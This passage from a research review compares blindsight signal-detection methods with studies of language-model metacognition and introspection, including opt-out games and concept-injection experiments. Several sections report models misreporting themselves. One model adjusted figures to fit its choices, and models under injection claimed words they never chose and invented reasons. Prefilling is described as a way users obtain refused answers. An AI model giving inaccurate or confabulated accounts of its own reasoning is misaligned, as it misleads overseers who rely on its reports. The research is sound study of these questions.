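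A high forced-choice score shows that information about the stimulus reached the process that made the choice, so the subject isn't completely blind in the ordinary sense of having no visual information. However, the orthodox reading and Phillips's reading can predict the same score. Choosing between them requires a theory of how evidence, criteria and experience are related, even with perfect measurements of d′ and c.

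Michel and Lau ask what evidence could convince someone who attributes every criterion effect to response bias. If two conditions have equal sensitivity, the signal detection model allows them to differ only in criterion, and this person has already decided that the criterion can't reflect awareness. Researchers who always treat a conservative criterion as perceptual have the same problem, because they can't discover that a patient was only reluctant to report.

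Both sides can agree that GY's reports are grounded to some degree, because they change with the contrast, speed and location of the stimulus. His "no" may depend on the strength of a visual signal whether or not he experiences that signal. Showing that a report depends on an internal state therefore does not show that the state is conscious, which would require assumptions that forced-choice scores cannot provide.

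## Graded scales, wagers and opt-out choices

When GY says he saw nothing, his answer depends partly on how much evidence he needs before he calls something seeing. Researchers can't remove this criterion, but they can offer more than two answers, have people bet money on their choices, or let them skip trials when they feel unsure. Skipping a trial requires no words, so researchers can use this method with animals. It also suits language models, whose statements about themselves may only repeat what they learned in training.

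### The Perceptual Awareness Scale

The Perceptual Awareness Scale has four levels: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience and a clear experience. Its developers let healthy volunteers devise their own ratings of how clearly they saw something, and the volunteers consistently used four levels. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi, 2016) tested the scale on SL, a woman whose stroke had destroyed V1 in her left hemisphere.

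In the first experiment, SL chose between two alternatives, such as red and green, for stimuli in her blind field. After each choice, she said whether she had seen the feature or guessed it. In the second, she instead rated the clarity of her experience on the scale. Chance performance was 50 percent in both experiments.

| Feature | Said "seen" | Correct when "guessed" | Rated a glimpse or more | Correct with no experience | Correct with a glimpse |
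|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 1.3% | 56.9% | 60.5% | 55.1% | 53.3% |
| Color | 0.6% | 60.4% | 58.4% | 50.2% | 51.2% |
| Contrast | 43.8% | 61.0% | 99.1% | too few trials | 65.5% |
| Moving grating | 1.6% | 53.3% | 40.4% | 52.8% | 48.4% |
| Moving bar | 10.0% | 55.3% | 66.7% | 47.4% | 50.6% |

When SL could give only two answers, she seemed to have type I blindsight. Her "guesses" were significantly better than chance for every feature except the moving grating. With the graded scale, she reported some awareness on an average of 65 percent of trials, up from 11 percent. She now beat chance only on contrast, where she almost always reported at least a glimpse. Mazzi and colleagues concluded that she has degraded conscious vision, not blindsight.

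The rise in reported awareness is good evidence that the two-answer question had missed some of SL's awareness. In the orientation sessions, she reported a glimpse on only 1.25 percent of trials with no stimulus, so she wasn't just giving higher ratings to everything. Her sensitivity to whether a stimulus had appeared was high (d′ = 2.51), and her criterion was +0.99. Mazzi and colleagues interpret this criterion as a bias toward reporting a stimulus, but by the standard formula a positive value means that SL was biased against reporting one, even with the scale.

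The accuracy figures are weaker evidence that her correct choices depended on awareness. If the "guesses" about color in the first experiment had included many unacknowledged glimpses, her choices in the second should have been accurate when she reported a glimpse, but she was at chance whatever her rating. Sorting the same trials on a new scale can't lower their overall accuracy, so something else must have changed. The second experiment also included very difficult stimuli and blank trials, which may have made the task harder. When judging contrast, SL reported no experience on only 3 of 320 trials, so her accuracy without awareness is unknown.

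The question also changed. Someone who glimpses a flash without seeing its color can truthfully say both that they guessed the color and that they had a brief visual experience.

### Betting on an answer

*Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness* (Persaud, McLeod and Cowey, 2007) proposed a way to measure awareness without asking about it. GY, a blindsight patient, judged whether a pattern had appeared in his blind field, then bet a small or large amount on his answer. He won the bet if he was right and lost it if he was wrong. He was right on about 70 percent of trials but placed the large bet on only 48 percent of his correct answers.

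This cost him money, because with an accuracy of 70 percent, a bet of 1 earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per trial, and a bet of 2 earns 0.8. GY would have earned more by betting high every time, even if he couldn't tell his correct answers from his wrong ones. Persaud and colleagues concluded that he wasn't aware that his decisions were correct. They reached the same conclusion about healthy people who judged whether letter strings followed hidden rules.

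A later overview, *Post-decision wagering* (Persaud, 2009), gives two advantages of betting over verbal reports. Betting for money gives people a reason to reveal knowledge they might otherwise keep to themselves, and it doesn't require them to interpret words such as "aware" or "confident".

The main objection, from Schurger and Sher, is that most people dislike losing money more than they like winning the same amount. Suppose that a loss matters λ times as much to someone as an equal gain, and that p is their chance of being right. Raising the bet then pays off, by their own values, only if:

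p > λ / (1 + λ)

When λ is 1, the threshold is 50 percent. Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, estimated an average λ of 2.74 in 13 volunteers, which puts the threshold at 73 percent. This threshold is approximate because their full model also allows each extra pound to be worth less than the last. But a person with this λ who knew they were right 70 percent of the time could sensibly bet low on every trial.

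Fleming and Dolan also showed that bets can change while perception stays the same. Their volunteers judged whether a briefly shown string of letters was a word, then bet either 50p or a larger amount (£1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block). As the larger amount increased, people chose it less often after correct answers, but their d′ for the word judgments didn't change. Most of the effect was a shift in the criterion for betting high.

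For the hardest stimuli, type 2 d′ also fell, from 0.91 with £1 bets to 0.50 with £10 bets. More cautious betting alone shouldn't have caused this, since type 2 d′ tends to rise with caution. High stakes therefore seem to have made the bets less informative as well as rarer.

Persaud replies that control experiments with the same person can account for differences in how people value money. For example, researchers can compare GY's blind field with his normal field, because he presumably dislikes losses equally in both. In the 2011 experiment that matched his performance in the two fields, his bets differed only in how well they tracked his accuracy.

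Another solution is to remove the extra risk from the bet. Dienes and Seth let people stake the same amount on either their own answer or a random process. Someone who thinks their answer has the better chance of winning should choose it, however much they hate losing. In Dienes and Seth's experiment on hidden letter rules, ordinary bets correlated with people's risk aversion, but these choices did not. People's answers were still better than chance when they preferred the random process, so loss aversion can't explain all such results.

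Persaud's answer to another objection is less convincing. Clifford and colleagues showed that a signal detection model could reproduce GY's results using the same evidence for his answers and his bets. Persaud responds that GY used this evidence well for his answers but not for his bets, which is hard to explain unless he lacked awareness. But a high criterion for betting would explain it, whether it came from unawareness or from caution.

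### Opt-out tests for animals

Animals can't rate their confidence, so researchers let them decline tests instead. In a typical experiment, an animal classifies stimuli of varying difficulty to earn food and can skip any trial. If it mostly skips trials it would have got wrong, it seems to know when it is unsure.

The usual objection to opt-out tests on animals is that the animal may be responding to the stimulus, not to its own uncertainty. Suppose it earns food for telling dense patterns of dots from sparse ones. Patterns of medium density are the hardest to classify, so they lead to food least often. The animal could learn to skip them by treating "medium" as a third category, just as it learned to choose "dense" for dense patterns.

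Robert Hampton avoided this problem in a 2001 experiment on memory in rhesus monkeys. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then chose between a memory test and a less attractive but guaranteed reward. During the choice, the screen looked the same whether or not the monkey remembered the picture. On other trials, the monkey had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on those they had to take, and nothing on the screen could explain the difference.

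This solution isn't available in most tests of language models, because the question remains in the model's input when it decides whether to answer.

### The Delegate Game

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) adapted the opt-out test for language models. Ackerman tested 17 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on 447 difficult science questions and 500 obscure factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

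Each model first had to answer every question. In the Delegate Game, it then received a record of 50 earlier questions, which showed its own answers, usually without saying whether they were right, and which questions a fictional teammate had got right. For each new question, the model could answer or pass the question to the teammate to maximize the team's score. A model that could detect its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it had got wrong in the first round.

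A model could also pass on questions that merely look hard. Ackerman therefore used partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after removing what other variables can predict. These variables included topic, question length, the share of non-letter characters and, for science questions, human difficulty ratings. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

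Many models still chose to answer more often when they had been right in the first round. The effect was weak, with a partial correlation of at most 0.3, and few models showed it on all four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better.

Whether an answer was right is an imperfect measure of the model's confidence. Ackerman also used the entropy of the first-round token probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread over the options. With four options, entropy is 2 bits if all are equally likely and about 0.24 bits if one has a probability of 97 percent and the others 1 percent each. The models don't receive these probabilities as input, but their activations might contain a related signal. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the models with available token probabilities delegated more when first-round entropy had been high. The highest partial correlation was almost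 0.5.

Differences in how willing models are to delegate partly explain why the correlations aren't higher. Some models hardly ever delegated, even when the teammate had answered all 50 earlier questions correctly, and OpenAI's models almost always leaned toward answering. These are differences in criterion, not sensitivity, but a model's criterion can hide its knowledge of its own limits, just as GY's may hide his vision.

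The models also relied heavily on how hard a question looked, often at least as much as on their earlier uncertainty. They didn't always use these cues well. Several delegated more when a factual question called for a number, although they had been better than average at such questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than either member alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones.

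Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions when the prompt allowed it to. In one explanation it said it had answered 11 of the 50 earlier questions correctly, and in others it said 32. Ackerman suspects that it adjusted the figures to fit its choices, much as people invent reasons for their own choices.

Ackerman also asked the models whose token probabilities were available to rate their confidence directly. In most cases, these ratings tracked the question's apparent difficulty more closely than the delegation decisions did, and tracked entropy less closely. Choices in a simpler game, where models could pass on a question or risk losing a point, also depended more on apparent difficulty than choices in the Delegate Game did. Including a teammate seems to have reduced this dependence but not eliminated it.

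### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the first round and is told that its earlier answer was wrong, even if it was right. It must then give a different answer without seeing the earlier one. To succeed, it must work out what it would have said and avoid it.

Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different. As a baseline, Ackerman told them their answer had been lost and they should choose again. If a model changes 20 percent of its answers after this neutral message and 60 percent in the game, its score is (60 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.5. A score of 1 means the model always changes its answer in the game. The best models scored only about 0.5.

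A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices noisier. Ackerman checked for these strategies in 12 models. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results that none of these strategies could explain on either set of multiple-choice questions. When these three models changed their answer, they tended to pick their second choice from the first round, as one would expect if they had identified their first choice and rejected it.

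The pattern differed from the one in the Delegate Game, so anticipating an answer and judging its reliability may be separate abilities. But a model can succeed at this task without any memory of the first round, by answering the question again internally and then suppressing the result.

### Changing the stakes

An agent that uses its uncertainty well should also respond to the cost of a mistake. Servajean and Servajean tested this with the same three models and two-choice tasks as in their confidence experiments. In some prompts, they described one of the two answers as high-risk. If a model responds sensibly, it should demand more evidence before giving that answer. The table shows the criterion, c, which is higher when the model needs more evidence for the second answer:

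| Task | Model | First answer risky | No risk stated | Second answer risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | −0.63 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| | Mistral | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | −1.21 | −0.13 | 1.00 |
| | DeepSeek | −0.43 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| | Mistral | −0.27 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | −1.43 | −0.03 | 0.77 |
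| | DeepSeek | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| | Mistral | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

GPT-5 shifted its criterion in the right direction every time, and by far the most. If its d′ stayed at the 2.31 measured in the confidence experiments, GPT-5 would misclassify about 52 percent of the speech-or-writing sentences for which the first answer is correct when that answer was risky, but only about 2 percent when the second answer was risky. DeepSeek and Mistral also shifted in the right direction in most cases.

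Sensitivity mostly stayed the same, as expected if only the criterion shifts. It changed clearly in 4 of 27 comparisons, including a 41 percent difference for GPT-5 on the missing "the".

This is useful control over a model's decisions, but a model can show it without monitoring its uncertainty. If the warning makes one answer less likely by a fixed amount on every trial, the model will give that answer only when the evidence for it is strong. The criterion then shifts even though nothing in the model represents how sure it is.

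Models can also use their confidence and still handle the stakes badly. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), seven open-weight models could answer a question themselves or give up points to consult an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong one earned nothing. At the largest deduction, consulting left the model with at most −0.5 points even when the expert was correct, so it was always worse than answering directly. The models still consulted the expert on 20.8 to 94.1 percent of trials, depending on the model.

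All seven models asked for help more often when their token probabilities showed low confidence, but the expert's stated accuracy barely affected how often they asked. When consulting was free, raising that accuracy from 60 to 95 percent should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from −4 to +6. A model that scores poorly in a game like this may therefore still have information about its own reliability and only be bad at working out when to use it.

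### What acting on confidence adds

A model can learn to write "I'm fairly sure" without the phrase being connected to what it does next. In an opt-out task, any information the model has must influence a choice. In the Delegate Game, that choice is an arbitrary response that the model's training is unlikely to have linked to uncertainty. Researchers can also check whether a model's statements and actions have a common source.

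Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared token probabilities with stated confidence in four models. The models first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence, then saw the questions again with the option to abstain. Both measures predicted when the models abstained, and each added information that the other lacked. Stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right from wrong answers.

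Token probabilities had about ten times as much effect on GPT-4o's abstention as question difficulty did. Kumaran and colleagues measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o got each question right over 20 runs with the options reordered. This is a more demanding control than question length or topic, and it makes it less likely that GPT-4o was only avoiding questions that looked hard.

The researchers also changed Gemma 3 27B's activations directly. Pushing the activations toward a low-confidence pattern made the model abstain on 66.5 percent of questions, while pushing them toward a high-confidence pattern reduced this to 7.0 percent. The researchers had derived these patterns by comparing trials on which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with trials on which the preference was weak, so the patterns may represent a tendency to answer instead of confidence in the answer.

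A model's decision to opt out can depend on its uncertainty even if it has no separate representation of that uncertainty. In this experiment, the option to abstain was a fifth number that competed with the four answers. Suppose it always has a probability of 30 percent. If the best answer has 55 percent, the model answers. If the other 70 percent is spread evenly over the four answers, each has 17.5 percent and the model abstains, but only because no answer is more probable than abstaining. Ackerman tested some of the models on a version of the Delegate Game in which they chose only between answering and delegating, and saw the question again later if they chose to answer. The link to entropy became weaker but generally remained, so this competition can't be the whole explanation.

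It is harder to rule out that the model judges the question instead of its own knowledge, because experimenters can't measure perfectly how easy a question looks. Suppose this apparent ease correlates at 0.7 with the model's accuracy, with its choice to answer, and with the experimenter's measure of ease, and that nothing else links the model's choices to its accuracy. Its choices and accuracy will then correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the experimenter's measure reduces this only to 0.33, slightly more than the highest value Ackerman found for any model. A model could therefore get this result by judging how easy the question looks, without using any other information about its own state.

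## Planting a state in the model and asking whether it notices

Experimenters can avoid confusing a model's own state with the apparent difficulty of a question by creating the state themselves. They can then keep the text the same on every trial while changing the state, and they know what the correct report would be.

Concept injection plants a state in a model and then tests whether the model reports noticing it. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likens the method to neurosurgery. This kind of intervention never happens in ordinary use.

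### How concept injection works

The experimenter first needs an activation pattern for a concept. Lindsey gave the model prompts of the form "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before it replied. Lindsey then subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The average contains whatever the prompts have in common, so the difference should mostly represent the word. For concepts that are harder to name, Lindsey compared two prompts that differed in one respect, such as whether the text was in capitals.

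A layer produces thousands of numbers for each token, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If the activations are (2, 5, 1) for "bread" and (1, 5, 3) on average for other words, the concept vector is (1, 0, −2). The experimenter adds a multiple of this vector to the model's activations in a different conversation:

new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

At a strength of 2, this adds (2, 0, −4) at each chosen token. The experimenter changes the numbers at only one layer, but every later layer computes its numbers from the changed ones.

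In the new conversation, the experimenter tells the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials. The experimenter then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model replies. Control trials use the same text without an injection.

A model's claim to have detected an injection is more informative than a mention of the injected concept, which would prove little, as in Lindsey's "love" example. Morris and Plunkett call it "causal bypassing" when an intervention produces an accurate report without going through the state being reported. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up study by Macar, Lindsey and colleagues, says that Morris and Plunkett consider detection of injected concepts the strongest existing test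 against causal bypassing.

### How often Claude noticed

Lindsey injected the patterns of 50 randomly chosen words into nine Claude models. Lindsey counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition enforces Lindsey's internality criterion.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the nine models claimed to detect anything in 100 control trials. The underlying false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, but lucky guesses can't explain the successes, because the model would also have had to guess the right word.

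Lindsey counted an injection trial as a success only if the model both noticed the injection and named the right concept, but counted any claim of detection on a control trial as a false alarm. The 20 percent is therefore not a hit rate in the signal detection sense, and the models may have noticed more than 20 percent of the injections.

Opus 4.1's success rate peaked when Lindsey injected the pattern about two thirds of the way through its layers. With injections in later layers, the model sometimes reported detecting the concept only after it had appeared in its reply. In one case, it denied detecting anything, compared its mental state to "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself.

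The strength of the injection also affected what the model reported. The model usually reported nothing when the injection was weak, and when it was very strong, the concept took over the reply. One model injected with "vegetables" wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Even at moderate strengths, a concept could influence the text without being reported. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

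Post-training had a large effect. Models trained only to predict text often reported injections on control trials, and none had more successes than false alarms. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" versions of the Claude models, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests. Some of these had many false alarms, but others did better than the production versions. Post-training therefore seems to affect both how well a model can detect an injection and how readily it reports one. Macar and colleagues also found that the ability emerges in post-training.

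### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question, or less sure of its usual no. To test this, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. The injections did not make it answer yes more often.

Claiming to detect a thought also lets a model talk about the concept it is being pushed towards. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that a model could talk about any concept even if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18 percent of 50 trials.

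Neither control rules out a narrower bias, in which an injection makes a model say yes to strange questions about minds and experiences but not to ordinary ones. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, looked for this bias in two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected 821 concepts at many layers and strengths and, like Lindsey, found little sign that the injections made the models say yes to ordinary questions.

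Lederman and Mahowald also asked a model under injection whether *another* model had received an injected thought. At many layers, it said yes as often as it did when asked about itself, so a yes at those layers can't count as evidence that it noticed the injection. They interpreted this control differently in an earlier version of their paper, and now concentrate on layers where the model rarely said yes about another model.

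Even at one of the better settings, Qwen answered yes 29 percent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It also answered yes in 16 percent of its coherent replies when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injection in itself more often than it answered yes to any of these control questions, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that bias doesn't explain the whole effect.

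That seems right for the settings they chose, but the remaining effect is smaller than the raw detection rate implies. The raw rate looks like pure sensitivity because the models never claimed an injection on trials without one. But an injection can also make a model say yes to false questions, such as whether it has hands. In that case, a fairer baseline is how often the model says yes to similar false questions under the same injection. Lindsey's unrelated questions can't supply that baseline for Opus 4.1.

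*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al.) traced detection to computations spread over several directions in the model's activations, and no single direction could explain it. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the bias explanation, in which every injection pushes the model along one "yes" direction.

### Noticing that something is wrong without knowing what

Lindsey required a model to detect the injection and name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald scored these separately:

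| Model | Highest detection rate | Highest rate of naming the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

These percentages exclude incoherent replies. Qwen's 53.9 percent may be too high, because another comparison in the same paper gives a maximum of 36.6 percent for what appears to be the same condition. Both of Llama's figures come from the same layer, where about 41 percent of its claims of detection included the right concept.

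When Qwen named the wrong concept, the answer was "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3 percent. The wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the injected concept was. If the models had partial access to that concept, their errors should have been related to it, such as "river" for "sea".

The preference for apples is only partly explained. When asked to "Name a word", Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97 percent, so it may use the word as a default, but Llama gives it only 0.01 percent on the same prompt. Lindsey noticed a similar preference in the helpful-only version of Opus 4, which most often named "apple" or "elephant" when it falsely claimed to detect a thought.

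Lederman and Mahowald think the models detect only that something is unusual. In their view, a model names the right concept because the injection continues during its reply and makes that word more likely once it has to name something. Three further experiments support this explanation:

- They made the concept word appear in the conversation before the question, as though the model had said it. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its detection rate by at most 11.4. Llama's rates rose by up to 9.3 and 7.8 points.
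- They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began its reply. It then mentioned the right concept much less often.
- They measured when the guess appeared in the reply. Wrong guesses came earlier than correct ones, as would happen if the injection needed time to overcome a default answer.

Stopping the injection is the most direct test because it removes the proposed cause of the correct answers. The first result is less decisive because any model that detects something wrong could easily guess a word already in the conversation, and because detection rates also rose.

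Lederman and Mahowald compare their explanation to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who respond to a real influence but invent a story about it. Some of Lindsey's results also fit this explanation. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognized the concept. At a suitable strength, the model detected a subtracted concept vector about as often as an added one, but the words it named after a subtraction had no clear pattern.

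The LessWrong post *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* reports no successes by Lindsey's strict standard, despite searching several layers and strengths. Its author suspects that Anthropic's post-training gives Claude an ability that Llama lacks. However, Lederman and Mahowald found that the same Llama model could sometimes detect and name concepts, so the null result may be due as much to the settings and scoring as to the model.

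### Accepting a word the model didn't choose

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the content of the injection clearly mattered. Users can write part of a model's reply for it, a technique called prefilling, and some do this to get answers the model would otherwise refuse to give. It is therefore useful for models to be able to tell their own words from someone else's.

Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied, correctly, that it had been an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but injected the pattern for "bread" while the model read the sentence. Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason for saying it.

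Injecting a different word had less effect, so the change wasn't just a reaction to the disturbance. Injecting "bread" only after the prefilled answer didn't have a similar effect, so the model's reply depended on what its activations had contained before the word appeared.

When the model says it meant to say "bread", its report is grounded but false, because the experimenter chose the word. A report can depend on an internal state and still mislead if someone has tampered with that state.

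The result doesn't contradict Lederman and Mahowald, who studied a different task in different models. The two tasks also seem to use different mechanisms in Claude. The prefill test worked best with injections slightly over halfway through the layers, while injections at the layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect on it.

Lindsey interprets the result as evidence that the model checks its earlier intentions. Another possible explanation is that the model judges afresh whether "bread" suits the sentence, and the injection makes bread seem more relevant. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy the sentence word for word, to make sure that the injection had not overwritten the text. But a model can copy a sentence perfectly even if the injection has changed which words it treats as suited to that sentence. Lindsey accepts that the model might do something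 between recalling an intention and working out its answer again.

### Injections and odd instructions

In Lindsey's main experiment, every trial was either normal or injected, so a model that sensed only that something was unusual would answer the same way as one that sensed injections. To separate these possibilities, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) adds a third kind of trial, the "gaslight" condition, which leaves the activations alone but puts an odd instruction before the question. The instruction tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept.

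| Trial | If the model detects injections | If the model detects anything unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | "No injection" | "No injection" |
| Injected concept | "Injection" | "Injection" |
| Odd instruction | "No injection" | "Injection" |

In signal detection terms, what d′ measures depends on which trials the experimenter treats as noise. Suppose a model reports an injection on 40 of 100 injected trials, 40 of 100 trials with an odd instruction, and none of 100 normal trials. Its d′ is about 2.3 if the normal trials are the noise, but 0 if the odd-instruction trials are.

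Singh and colleagues tested several open-weight models with 32 concepts. When the models could answer only "injection" or "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B showed the same pattern as Claude, with very few false alarms on normal trials and a fair number of detections. They also labeled odd instructions as injections.

Singh and colleagues then let the models choose a third answer, for cases where someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3 strongly preferred to say that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two answers but also failed with three. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported any intervention.

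The errors are weaker evidence in the two-answer version. A person told to be obsessed with sushi might reasonably say that someone had put a thought into their head if the only alternative was to say that nothing had happened. The three-answer prompt explicitly distinguishes such an instruction from an injected thought, and the models still failed. Their claims of injection are therefore not reliable evidence that anyone has changed their activations.

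However, the models may have failed for different reasons. Llama and Qwen3 leaned towards different answers, and the wording of the prompt affected the results, so some models may have had trouble with the task itself. But Singh and colleagues also tried other wordings, and whenever a model reproduced Lindsey's result with two answer options, it failed with three.

Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because only Anthropic can alter their activations. In one of Lindsey's experiments, he injected a word while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the Claude models gave both answers correctly at rates well above chance, so they weren't mistaking the injected word for text. But each question told the model whether to report the sentence or the word it was thinking about.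 The model never had to work out whether something odd had come from the text or from an injection, which Singh and colleagues' models failed to do.

### Does noticing an injection require self-monitoring?

Singh and colleagues also argue that a model could pass their three-answer test without introspecting. They distinguish first-order processing, which represents things like the topic of a sentence, from second-order processing, which represents the system's own processing. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

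1. Introspection in the strong sense requires second-order processing. Some state must represent another of the system's states, for example as abnormal or as the result of a guess.
2. A report can depend on an internal state without any such representation. A model uses its activations to judge whether a film review is positive, but nobody takes this as evidence that it is introspecting.
3. The same is true of reports about the model itself. Suppose that injections make activations unusually large, and that large activations directly make the sentence "my activations were altered" more likely. The report would be reliable even if nothing in the model represented its activations as activations.
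4. A model with this simple detector and a model that really monitored itself could give identical answers, so accuracy on the injection task can't tell them apart.

They conclude that success on the task doesn't establish introspection in the strong sense. They don't conclude that language models lack it.

The disagreement with Lindsey is mainly about the third step. Lindsey treats the extra processing needed to answer "yes" as indirect evidence that the model represents its own state. The size detector in Singh and colleagues' example also needs extra processing, but we can describe that processing fully without mentioning thoughts.

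Claude probably doesn't detect injections by their size alone. Lindsey injected random patterns that were as large as a concept vector at a strength of 8, and Opus 4.1 noticed them on only 9 of 100 trials. Concept vectors worked best at strengths of 2 and 4. Whatever detects injections might respond to any strongly active concept that doesn't fit the context, which would still be first-order processing.

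One can also reject the first step and, like Comșa and Shanahan, count inferences about oneself as introspection. Singh and colleagues accept that a model could meet this standard more easily, and they argue only against the claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect themselves. They also admit they have no direct test for second-order processing, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

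They say better evidence would be a detector of abnormal processing that responds to many kinds of abnormality and whose output the model uses for other purposes, such as hedging an answer. The detector should also keep tracking injections when experimenters separate them from cues that usually accompany them. If the proposed cue is the size of the activations, for example, experimenters could make activations large without an injection, or inject a concept without making activations large.

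Their three-answer experiment doesn't test second-order processing either. A system could monitor its states well without knowing what caused them, as a person can feel dizzy without knowing why. It could also learn to recognize the traces that injections leave without monitoring anything. Singh and colleagues cite a study in which Rivera and Africa trained a Qwen model to detect injections. The trained model detected 95.5 percent of them with no false alarms. This shows that training can make such reports very reliable, but it doesn't show what kind of processing produces them.

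In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoid the argument by claiming less. They injected a concept during the first turn of a conversation and removed it before asking about it in the next. The transcript was the same with and without the injection, but under some prompts the model's responses carried information about whether they had injected a concept and which one. They propose that the injected pattern leaves a trace that the model uses when it answers. They call this introspection because the field already uses the word, and they say that none of their results requires second-order monitoring.

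This narrow, causal claim holds up against Singh and colleagues' argument, but it is still open to dispute. Lederman and Mahowald object that the experiment doesn't clearly separate recognizing a concept from merely being more likely to say it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that a general anomaly detector, combined with a lasting trace of the concept, could produce their results.

The narrow sense is often enough for someone who wants to use a model's reports. An engineer who asks whether anyone has altered a model's activations needs a reliable answer, whether or not the model represents its states as its own. For this engineer, the model's confusion of injections with odd instructions is a more serious problem than the lack of proof of second-order processing. If a report of an injection is actually a response to anything unusual, it is grounded in a real state but mislabels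 it.

### What laboratories would have to show

After a year of such experiments, *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) repeated them on a wide range of models. It was published through Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems could have morally relevant experiences. Shiller tested how much of the apparent introspection could be explained in other ways. He also examined how models' correct answers relate to their tendency to deny having mental states because they are AIs.

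Shiller calls the overall results "fairly messy". Other factors can explain much of what looks like access to internal states, and Shiller thinks these factors generally weaken the case for introspection, although there is no definite answer yet. This judgment assumes we shouldn't expect current training to produce introspection by default. A reader who does expect it could accept the same results and be less skeptical.

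Outside researchers can't inject concepts into closed models, which are the most plausible candidates for introspection. Shiller argues that the companies that can must now show that their models are different, because explanations without introspection account for similar behavior in open-weight models.

Anthropic could do this with tests like those in the open-weight experiments. It could ask a Claude model under injection whether another model has received an injected thought, or whether Claude itself feels as though it has hands. It could stop the injection before the reply begins and check whether Claude still names the concept. It could also include odd instructions and give Claude a separate answer option for them. If Claude still reported injections reliably and rarely confused them with odd text, the explanations that work for Llama and Qwen would not be enough to account for its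 reports. Lindsey's published results can't settle this for newer models because the experiments predate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

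## Telling reluctance to report from inability to detect

When a language model fails to report an injected concept, it may have no usable information about the injection, or it may need more evidence than the injection supplied before it answers yes. GY's denials raised the same problem, and a hit rate alone could not resolve it. With a language model, researchers can use a forced choice, change how readily the model answers yes, and examine the layers between the injection and the answer.

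### What a 20 percent hit rate could hide

Suppose a model reports 20 of 100 injections and makes no false alarms in 100 control trials. With the standard correction, which treats the false-alarm rate as about 0.5 percent, d′ is about 1.75 and c is about 1.7. An unbiased observer with this d′ would be right about 81 percent of the time on yes/no questions and about 89 percent in a forced choice between an injected trial and a control trial. A model that misses four out of five injections could therefore have quite good information about them.

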